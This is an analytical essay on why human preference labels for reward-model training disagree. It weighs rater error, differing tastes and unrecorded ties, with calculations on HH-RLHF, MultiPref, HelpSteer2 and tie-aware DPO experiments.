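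A network can't learn to predict misclicks in one set of pairs from misclicks in another. If the uncorrected models were better at predicting new human labels, at least some of the flipped labels must have come from something raters have in common, not from random error. It could be a real preference that GPT-4's judgments don't reflect, or a bias such as trusting confident answers.

The choice between human labels and GPT-4's therefore matters a lot. The researchers defend GPT-4 by reporting that, in their evaluations, it agreed with people 91% of the time and people agreed with one another 93%. Those rates are so much higher than the 63% for Anthropic's raters that the comparisons must have been easier, or the judges much more alike. They are weak evidence of how reliable GPT-4 is on the disputed pairs in HH-RLHF.

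The peer-reviewed version adds a method that largely avoids the dispute. It replaces each recorded label with a probability, σ(strength), and trains the network to match it. The pair of questions about running gets a target of almost exactly 50%, and the rater's choice in the study-tips pair gets 0.3%. If the strengths are accurate, these are reasonable targets whether the original label was a slip or an unlikely choice. Reversing the label instead gives every negative pair a target of 0%, including those with a strength of −0.1.

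### Strong contradictions are different

The study-tips pair is much harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. At a true margin of 5.86, the chance of a minority label is 1/(1 + e^5.86), or about 0.3%, so we would expect about three among 1,000 such pairs. Under the bell curve used above, margins this large hardly ever occur, and a dataset the size of HH-RLHF would almost certainly contain no minority labels at such margins. A few flipped labels would produce many more of these cases than ordinary disagreement would.

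The formula from the first section gives the probability that a label against the models is a flip, assuming that the models have the margin right:

| Strength of the label | If raters flip 1% of labels | If raters flip 5% of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 3% | 13% |
| −2 | 7% | 28% |
| −4 | 36% | 74% |
| −5.86 | 78% | 95% |

A developer who reverses every label with a negative strength will therefore mostly reverse honest minority labels, while one who reverses only those below −5 will mostly correct flipped ones. This is the strongest argument for the mislabelling view. It supports correcting the extreme labels, which are probably few, but not treating the lowest 20% as incorrect.

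The calculation relies on the margin being right, and the models could all be wrong in the same way. The ten strengths for the study-tips pair had a standard deviation of only 0.75, but the ten models share their starting point and their training labels, so the spread mainly reflects the effect of reordering the data. It would not reveal a bias that all ten picked up from the raters. Bai and colleagues found their reward model well calibrated, but a model can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about particular kinds of pairs. Searching 150,000 labels for the strongest contradictions also tends to select the pairs on which the models are most mistaken.

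If most raters comparing the two solutions to the compound-interest problem overlook the missing year and prefer the friendlier solution, the reward models learn to prefer it too. The label from the one rater who redid the calculation then has a strongly negative strength, and a developer who flips it removes the only correct label. Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive responses suggests that raters often share this kind of blind spot. Flipping works best on isolated slips and makes the dataset worse where most raters miss the same fact.

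Even so, anyone who reads the pair can see that the label preferring "That's a tough one." is almost certainly wrong. A sensible procedure would use negative strengths to find pairs worth rereading and leave any correction to a person.

### How contradicted labels became a noise rate

Wang and colleagues worded their first finding cautiously, writing that pairs with a negative strength "may have incorrect preference labels". A year later, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) stated without that caution that HH-RLHF "contains more than 25% of noise", citing Wang and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Yeh and colleagues.

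It is unclear what counts as noise in the 25% figure, because Im and Li define two kinds and the figure is not assigned to either. In "mislabelled" data, each label is reversed with a fixed probability ε. In "uncertain" data, the rater chooses the better response with probability σ(Δ/ω), where a larger ω brings the choice closer to a coin toss. When ω is 1, the second kind is the Bradley–Terry model, so a dataset that fits the standard theory perfectly is noisy by this definition.

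The 25% figure can hardly be a flip rate. If raters reversed 25% of their labels and every pair had an obvious winner, two raters would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, almost exactly the 63% that Bai and colleagues measured. Flips would then account for all of the disagreement, leaving no room for close pairs in HH-RLHF. If only the crowdworkers made mistakes, the maximum agreement would rise to 75%, which leaves some room for close calls, but that is a generous assumption about the researchers.

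Pan and colleagues report much higher figures. They used Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, and took the share of flagged items as the estimated noise ratio.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
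| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the details, but there they report only that they estimated the ratio with Cleanlab. They don't say which classifier produced the predictions, what data it was given, or how confident it had to be before an item was flagged.

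Each response in a comparison probably became a separate item, labelled good if the rater chose it and bad if the rater rejected it. HH-RLHF has about 170,000 comparisons, and the table lists 321,600 items, nearly twice as many. The method in the paper also scores one response at a time.

This would produce many flags even if no labels were wrong. Both explanations of the blue sky are good, but one of them has to be the rejected response. A classifier given only that response is dealing with a good answer labelled as bad. To estimate how often this happens, suppose that the two responses' rewards vary independently around the average for their prompt and produce the same bell curve of margins as before. Even a perfect judge of single responses would then disagree with about 35% of the labels, compared with 28% when judging pairs. The 35% makes Cleanlab's 39% much less alarming, although the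 two figures aren't strictly comparable because Cleanlab doesn't flag every disagreement.

It would also explain the sharp split in the table. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the paper's experiments use scores given to individual responses, such as a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, divided into high and low at the median. A classifier can predict such a label from the response alone. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses the rater preferred. If the Cleanlab estimates used the same labels as the experiments, the jump from 6% to 39% reflects the type of label more than how careful the raters were.

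The two high figures, 39% and 48%, are close to impossible if they are read as flip rates for pairs. If raters reversed 39% of their labels, two of them would agree at most 52% of the time. Flawless researchers would agree with such crowdworkers on at most 61% of pairs, and would reach 61% only if no pair was close. If raters reversed 48% of their labels, a label would favour the better response at most 52% of the time, so a developer would learn almost nothing from it.

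The estimates also determine how much data the paper's training method leaves out. It drops a share equal to the one Cleanlab flags, which would be 39% for HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues tested the method on the three datasets with low estimates, after deliberately flipping some labels, so their tests don't show what happens when a developer discards 39% of HH-RLHF.

### A flip probability for each pair

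A single error rate for a whole dataset is unrealistic in any case. Raters presumably overlook more in two long technical answers than in two short ones. *When Human Preferences Flip*, from December 2025, therefore gives each pair its own flip probability, ε. The chance q of seeing a recorded label follows the flip formula from the first section, with p, the probability that the current model assigns to that label, in place of σ(Δ). Training on the loss −log q multiplies the usual strength of each adjustment, 1 − p, by

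(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

With ε at 0, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. With ε at 0.05, the influence of the label in the study-tips pair, where p is about 0.003, drops from almost 1 to 0.05. The influence of a minority label on the sky pair, where p is 0.45, falls only from 0.55 to 0.49. A small flip probability therefore removes most of the influence of strong contradictions and little of the influence of close calls, which is roughly the weighting the earlier calculation supports.

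The difficulty starts when the flip probability, ε, reaches 0.5, where the factor is zero and the label has no effect. Above 0.5 the factor is negative, and training pushes the model towards the opposite of the recorded choice. A logistic regression estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and their rewards, including the size of the margin. A small margin can therefore raise ε. The researchers interpret an ε of 0.5 as ambiguity, and they welcome this effect because the loss then filters out such "low-margin samples".

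In the formula, an ε of 0.5 describes a rater who chooses at random, rather than a tie between the responses. It makes q equal 0.5 for any value of p, so the label contains no information about which response is better. This suits a pair of responses so long that nobody read them. One may be far better than the other, and the network should rely on what it has learned from similar pairs.

A tie also produces evenly split labels, but in that case the split is evidence that the responses are about equally good. Suppose the network gives the sky pair a margin of 2, which is much too large, and new labels on similar pairs split evenly. Under the ordinary loss, the opposed labels pull the margin down to zero, which is correct. With ε at 0.5 for these pairs, the labels have no effect, and the margin stays at 2.

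Treating a close call as a flipped label also conflicts with the researchers' own account of how labels arise. In that account, the rater first forms a judgement according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, may reverse it. A close call belongs to the first stage, where p is already near 0.5. If ε is also 0.5, the model counts the pair's closeness twice, the second time as an error.

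The proofs don't help with such pairs. One shows that the loss recovers the same model as clean data would, provided ε is never exactly 0.5. The other shows that the estimates of ε converge, provided p stays away from 0.5. The second condition is needed because flips don't change the even split on a tied pair, so we can't estimate how often raters flip ties from any number of labels on them.

For the main tests, the researchers removed most of the close pairs from UltraFeedback by dropping every pair whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100. They then computed a flip probability for each remaining pair from its features and reversed the label wherever that probability exceeded 0.8. With 40% of the labels reversed, a model trained with the new loss still ranked 71% of test pairs correctly, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO. That is a large gain, but unlike misclicks,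 the reversals followed a fixed rule that a regression can learn.

They also trained on the full dataset without adding any flips. Accuracy on clear test pairs rose from 68% to 73%, but the share of generated answers that beat the starting model's stayed at 67%. Language models, not people, labelled UltraFeedback, so even the rise in accuracy doesn't measure how many mistakes human raters make.

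## The view that raters who disagree want different things

Some people want a quick answer and others want a thorough one. If two such raters compare a short response with a long one, they will disagree even if both read carefully and choose the response they prefer. On this view, lasting differences between people cause much of the disagreement in preference data. A developer who deletes minority labels as mistakes is then deleting some people's preferences. Treating the disagreement as random noise and averaging it out may also produce a model that suits neither group.

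*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. The researchers studied two datasets with several raters per pair. In MultiPref, four raters judged each pair, marking one response as significantly or slightly better or declaring a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters separately scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of 1 between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

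Zhang and colleagues also released the individual raters' answers for both datasets, including those missing from the version of HelpSteer2 that *Whose Gold?* tried to use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites the fuller version of HelpSteer2 as an example for other dataset makers to follow.

### Ten causes of disagreement

A pair counts as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. On 11% and 15% of all pairs, raters had significant preferences on both sides. (The paper prints the first of these as 0.11%, which must be a slip. In the test sets the shares are 15% and 12%, so the two figures may also have changed places.)

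To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to another 50 pairs from each dataset.

| Cause | How the responses differ | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task underspecification | They answer different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | One gives more detail | 38% | 44% |
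| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | They assume different levels of expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | A refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One answers and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
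| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The four rows on refusals seem to count the same pairs twice, once by reason and once by form. If the percentages are shares of the 50 pairs, as most of them seem to be, the 5% can't be right, since each pair is 2% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes, rather than errors, cause most disagreements. By their count, more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or how raters interpret a vague prompt.

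The 14% and 24% in the last row are the shares of diverging pairs in which a *response* contained a mistake that some raters may have missed, or minded less than others did. They are not rates of wrong labels. The compound-interest pair would belong in this row. None of the ten causes covers misclicks or close calls, so if a rater misclicked on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity.

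The last row represents between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. With samples of only 50, the true share among diverging pairs could be anywhere from 7% to 26% in MultiPref and from 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2.

### Two opposed groups and an exact tie

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

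Suppose half of all raters prefer the short response by a margin of 3, and the other half prefer the long one by the same margin. As in the first section, each rater then picks her favourite about 95% of the time and repeats her answer 91% of the time. Two raters from the same group also agree 91% of the time, while two from different groups agree 9% of the time. A random pair of raters is equally likely to be from the same group or different groups, so two random raters agree 50% of the time.

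Suppose instead that everyone finds the two responses equally good. Two raters again agree 50% of the time, but each repeats her own answer only 50% of the time.

Adding more raters doesn't help to tell these cases apart if each rater answers once. In both cases, four raters split two against two 37.5% of the time and three against one 50% of the time. Following the same person over several pairs does help. If a member of either group compares a short response with a long one ten times, always with a margin of 3, she has a 92% chance of picking her favourite length at least nine times. Someone who doesn't care about length has only a 2% chance of picking one length or the other that often.

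The distinction matters because a reward model learns a margin of zero in both cases, which is correct and harmless for the tie. With the two groups, however, a language model that picks a length at random gives half its users the response they would usually reject, although it could satisfy about 95% of them if it were given each user's preference.

### Do the counts show differences in taste?

Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes afterwards, without asking the raters. They agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They also looked only at diverging pairs. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ somewhat in length or format, so they might have found just as many differences in style on pairs where all the raters agreed.

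Raters seem to care about length when they choose. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters explained their choices, and about a third of the explanations contain words about length or detail. But this count doesn't show that raters disagree about length, or that they would make the same choices again.

The share of diverging pairs is weak evidence too, because raters with identical tastes would also produce many of them. To estimate how many, suppose that all raters share the same rewards and that the margins follow the bell curve from the earlier sections. Suppose also that a rater reports a tie if her impressions of the two responses differ by less than 0.72, and a significant preference if they differ by more than 2. The first cut-off makes 26% of labels ties, which is the share that *ResponseRank* (2025) reports for MultiPref. The second cut-off is a guess and makes 36% of labels significant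 preferences.

The same assumptions predict how often MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers will disagree. *Whose Gold?* counts these disagreements on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other, as did the two crowdworkers.

| Measurement on MultiPref | Recorded | Expected if all raters share the same rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 34% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 10% |
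| The two experts disagree | 50% | 53% |
| Experts and crowdworkers, each unanimous, reach different verdicts | 24% | 25% |
| Experts and crowdworkers, each unanimous, pick opposite winners | 9% | 6% |

Chance accounts for most of the recorded disagreement. In the 9% of cases in the last row, the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers agree on the opposite choice. Chance alone would produce about two thirds of these cases. This doesn't rule out differences in taste, because the random term in the Bradley–Terry formula can represent them too.

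Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that strong preferences on both sides are hard to explain as indifference. MultiPref's raters could have declared a tie, and often did. For chance to produce strong opposition as often as in the table, raters facing two equal responses would have to call one of them significantly better 24% of the time, which is a lot for people with no preference. The calculation also depends heavily on the guessed cut-off. If only 26% of labels were significant preferences, chance would produce strong opposition on about 5% of pairs, and something else would have to explain the other 6%.

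But a strong preference may not last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who had called a response "much better" preferred it again three days later in only 74% of cases, compared with 91% for the two opposed groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that researchers should establish whether raters have stable preferences before treating disagreement as diversity of taste. By that standard, the ten causes are hypotheses about why raters disagreed, and most are plausible.

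### How reward models treat divided opinions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' outputs show which pairs divide raters. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, either on each pair's majority label or on all the individual labels. For each test pair, they measured the probability each model gave the response it scored higher.

The last column below shows the average for a model whose margins were all exactly right, assuming, as in the calculation above, that all raters share the same rewards.

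| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels | Expected with shared rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters agree on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% | 80% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% | 68% |
| Most raters declare a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% | 64% |

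Training on all labels, including the minority ones, makes the models less confident everywhere, as expected. But on MultiPref, the models are about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. If raters disagreed only because the responses were close, the models should be less confident on the diverging pairs.

The MultiPref models can detect closeness to some extent. With all labels, their confidence is 9 points lower on ties than on agreed pairs, a little over half the expected gap. If diverging pairs were close calls, confidence should therefore be about 7 points lower on them, but it is less than 1 point lower. This is better evidence against the close-call explanation than the list of causes, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the pairs. It doesn't prove that the raters differ in taste, though. If only half of them notice the missing year in the compound-interest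 solution, they will also disagree about a pair that isn't close.

HelpSteer2 gives the view less support. There the drop from agreed to diverging pairs is 4 points with all labels, not far from what closeness alone would produce in a model of that quality.

Zhang and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry model for the missing drop. The formula can represent an even split, but a developer can't tell from a single reward per response whether the split comes from two opposed groups or from a tie.

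### Rewards with a spread

Their alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response instead of a single reward. The difference between two rewards is then a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B.

The correlation ρ is higher for pairs that more raters called a tie, and is used only in training. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 in either direction counts as a slight preference, and anything larger counts as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares of these answers match the recorded ones.

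Two pairs can both have a mean difference of zero but different standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 3, the model predicts 13% ties, 25% slight preferences and 62% significant ones. If it is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties, 31% slight preferences and almost no significant ones. Choices between A and B alone would be evenly split for both pairs, so the model can distinguish them only because raters also recorded ties and the strength of their preferences.

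The spread still doesn't show whether the disagreement is between raters or within a single rater. One rater whose opinion swings from day to day would produce the same predicted shares as two groups with fixed and opposite tastes.

The researchers tested how well the models could pick out divided pairs, those with significant preferences on both sides. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen agreed one, where 0.5 is chance. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small reward difference as the sign of a divided pair.

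| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier that predicts each score from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The paper's headline gain of 0.16 is correct for both datasets, but a different model achieves it on each. On MultiPref, the model with a mean and spread scores 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the better Bradley–Terry model. On HelpSteer2, the same design gains only 0.09, and the 0.16 comes from the classifier, which needs scores for individual responses. Each test set contains about 70 strongly divided pairs, so sampling error could move any of these figures by roughly 0.08.

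An AUROC of 0.615 is a modest success. The new model still ranks an agreed pair above a divided one almost 40% of the time, but it predicts individual labels as well as the best ordinary model does.

The researchers then used the HelpSteer2 classifier to search WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real user requests. On 21 of the 50 prompts that the classifier rated most divisive, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight more of the 50 were underspecified. On six of those, one model asked the user for clarification, and that response lost five times. So a developer can use such a classifier to find prompts that call for a deliberate policy, even if it doesn't show why people disagree about them.

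A later paper, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), takes up the idea of a spread. It turns the votes on each pair in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and the newer HelpSteer3 into a probability, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. It then discards every pair whose votes are evenly split. With four raters and no ties, that would remove 37.5% of the pairs on which two equal groups hold opposite views, which are the clearest cases of the disagreement such a model is supposed to capture.

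### Do individual raters have their own tastes?

If lasting tastes explain much of the disagreement, a model given the rater's identity should do clearly better than one without it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, looked for lasting differences between raters in PRISM, where people scored responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, he fitted a straight line that converts a shared reward into that person's scores, then pulled each line towards the average to avoid overfitting. The typical error in predicting scores fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3.

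Raters differ in lasting ways, but these differences can't explain why they prefer different responses. Some people give higher scores overall or use more of the scale, and neither habit changes which response they score higher. Accounting for these habits left accuracy in predicting the preferred response at 68.3%. Only one rater's fitted line sloped downwards, which would mean preferring responses the shared model ranks lower. A single line per person would miss more specific tastes, such as a liking for short answers. Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual data. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically detectable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how high people scored responses.

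Raj's result also casts some doubt on the 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs with significant preferences in opposite directions. A rater who uses the whole scale will reach a two-point difference more easily, so her preferences may look stronger than they are.

Lasting disagreement may also come from differences in values. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tired user who asks for medical advice. Two raters who both value accuracy and reassurance may prefer different responses because they rank the two differently. The researchers could infer how annotators of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF prioritised such principles, which supports the view that values matter. But they also found that annotators often used their freedom arbitrarily, which supports the objection that many labels don't follow from any values.

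In the most direct test so far, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each participant talked to four language models without knowing which was which. One had been trained on that person's own past ratings, and another on everyone's pooled ratings. The other two were an off-the-shelf Llama model, which had only its developer's generic preference training, and a model given a description of the user in its prompt. Participants preferred the first two models to the other two, but the personal model was only marginally better than the pooled one.

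That result doesn't support the view that people want very different things, but the test had limited power to detect such differences. PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, and tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues also point out that pooled training can pick up some individual preferences indirectly, because different people ask different kinds of questions. Most importantly, the original PRISM models had instructions to keep their responses under 50 words. The personal model therefore had little chance to learn who likes long answers, and differing tastes in length are the most common source of disagreement on Zhang and colleagues' list.

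## The view that close pairs are ties and should be recorded as ties

A rater who finds the two explanations of why the sky is blue equally good can't say so on a form that offers only A and B, so she picks more or less at random. Anyone who reads the labels later will have trouble telling these random picks from careless answers. On this view, the form causes much of the apparent error in preference data, and the remedy is to add an option for ties.

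Raters often declare ties when they can. MultiPref's raters called 26% of comparisons ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response or declare a draw. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each of their three datasets were draws. If the site had made users pick a winner, those votes might have been random.

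Developers often throw close pairs away. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta had raters for its Llama 3 models choose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and then discarded the pairs given the two weaker grades. The developers of Qwen2 used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, which also leaves out close pairs. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) call discarding close pairs wasteful, since those judgements cost as much to collect as the others.

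### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Statisticians found ways to add ties to the Bradley–Terry model more than fifty years ago. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences. In their model, the rater forms an impression of each response, as before, but declares a tie if the two impressions differ by less than a threshold α. The probabilities are

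P(A) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

When α is 0, the tie probability is 0 and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The model is usually written with ν = e^α, which makes the tie probability (ν² − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

Roger Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A against B are e^Δ, and he wanted the same odds to hold among the raters who do pick a winner. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to √(P(A) · P(B)), the geometric mean of the two other chances. The result is

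P(A) = 1/D

P(B) = e^(−Δ)/D

P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−Δ/2)/D,

where D = 1 + e^(−Δ) + 2ν · e^(−Δ/2). Here ν = 0 removes the ties.

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and to 1 in Davidson's, so that raters call two equal responses a tie half the time. With these values, the models predict:

| Margin Δ | Rao–Kupper: A | Tie | B | Davidson: A | Tie | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
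| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |

At a margin of 1, Bradley–Terry predicts that 27% of labels will favor the worse response. With a tie button, that share falls to between 11% and 14%, depending on the model. If either model is right, about half of the labels favoring the worse response on such pairs would become ties.

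The two models differ most on obvious pairs. Davidson's formula with ν = 1 describes a rater who makes two independent Bradley–Terry choices at half the margin and declares a tie if they conflict. For the boiling-point pair, which has a margin of 6, it predicts that 9% of raters would call 100 °C and 50 °C equally good answers. The Rao–Kupper model predicts 0.7%, which is easier to believe.

### Dropping ties, splitting them or modelling them

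When raters declare ties, a developer can drop the ties, count each one as half a win for each side, or train with a model that has a tie probability. The best choice depends on how the raters decide. The table shows the margin that training with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on many labels would produce if the raters followed one of the two models above.

| True margin | Ties dropped, Rao–Kupper raters | Ties dropped, Davidson raters | Ties split, Rao–Kupper raters | Ties split, Davidson raters |
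| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 3.00 | 2.54 | 1.50 |

Dropping ties doesn't distort the margins if the raters follow Davidson's model, because the remaining choices keep the Bradley–Terry odds. If the raters follow Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties inflates small margins by half, about as much as majority voting among three raters does.

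Splitting ties makes the margins too small in both cases. Under the Rao–Kupper model, raters who declare a tie still lean slightly towards the better response. When A is better by a margin of 1, about 62% of these raters had a better impression of A, but splitting the ties gives A only 50%.

Modelling the ties recovers the true margin only if the developer picks the right model. With the parameters fixed as above, fitting Davidson's model to Rao–Kupper raters turns a margin of 1 into 1.54, and fitting the Rao–Kupper model to Davidson raters turns it into 0.66. The first error is larger than the error from either dropping or splitting the same raters' ties, while the second is larger than the error from dropping them but not from splitting them. None of these methods changes which response comes out ahead.

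### Training DPO with ties

Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO. They kept DPO's definition of the margin and replaced the Bradley–Terry probability with P(A) for pairs with a winner and P(tie) for tied pairs.

If a language model assigns a margin of 2 to a tied pair, ordinary DPO still requires the developer to name a winner. Choosing the winner at random lowers the margin on average, with a strength of 0.38, but raises it when the choice is the response already ahead. The tie term always lowers this margin towards zero, with a strength here of 0.67 in the Rao–Kupper version and 0.23 in Davidson's, and has no effect when the margin is zero.

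To test this, the researchers had BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-parameter model, translate each sentence 32 times from Chinese or French into English. An automatic metric, BLEURT, scored every translation against a reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The data for summaries of Reddit posts had only human choices between two summaries, so the researchers first trained a model with DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each post as tied. About 15% of the summary pairs were ties.

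Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, made translations and summaries worse. The two new versions avoided this loss and did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model. Chen and colleagues attribute this closeness to the tied pairs. In ideal DPO training, if people choose each response half the time, the trained model should keep the starting model's ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

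The tie term had its clearest effect on margins. The table shows the average margin and standard deviation on new Chinese–English pairs, with DPO's β set to 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

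The model trained only on clear pairs made near-certain predictions for nearly every tied pair, in one direction or the other. Its average of 0.7 hides this because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A developer who discards close pairs may likewise end up with a model that treats every pair as clear.

The effect would probably be milder with human data. BLEURT labelled the clear translation pairs, always in favour of the higher score, so there were no minority labels to limit the margins. The ties in these experiments were not declared by people either. The experiments show that the tie term works as intended when the ties are real, but they don't show whether the ties raters declare are real.

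### Graded answers

A tie button is the simplest kind of graded scale. Many forms also let raters say that a response is "slightly" or "much" better, and a slight preference, like a tie, suggests a close pair.

Liu and colleagues turn each answer into a number z between 0 and 1. A win for A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for B as 0, and "slightly better" might count as 0.75. The loss for a pair is

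−z · log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) · log σ(−Δ),

which splits ties in the way described above. Their one assumption is that the average answer equals the share of people who prefer A. They compare this to Francis Galton's report of 787 fairgoers who guessed the weight of an ox: individual guesses varied widely, but the average was only one pound off. If 80% of people prefer A, for instance, 60% wins for A and 40% ties also average to 0.8. The researchers suggest telling raters outright that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. That would help to satisfy the assumption, but it asks raters to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

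Under this assumption, labels on a finer scale have the same average as choices between A and B but vary less. A network therefore needs fewer labels to learn the same thing. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this and tested it with two small language models and labels from a large reward model. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

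| Answers available | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| A, tie or B | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The tie button alone accounts for most of the gain, but the simulation's assumptions favour it. The simulated raters never picked the worse response once they could declare a tie. For a pair that 80% of people would decide in favour of A, they gave the same mix as above, 60% wins for A and 40% ties. The strongly divided pairs in MultiPref show that real raters do sometimes pick the worse response even when they can declare a tie.

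A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied how many of them were ties. The loss here measures how far the predicted probabilities are from those of the large reward model. A network that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

| Share of ties | Llama, accuracy | Gemma, accuracy | Llama, loss | Gemma, loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
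| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that including a certain proportion of ties in the training data improves reward models. Accuracy rose by one or two points on pairs like the training data, but results on RewardBench were mixed. The effect on the loss was much larger. Without ties, both models had a worse loss than if they had predicted 50% for every pair, and making a quarter of the training pairs ties fixed this. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, ties mainly improved how well the models' confidence was calibrated and had little effect on which response they ranked first.

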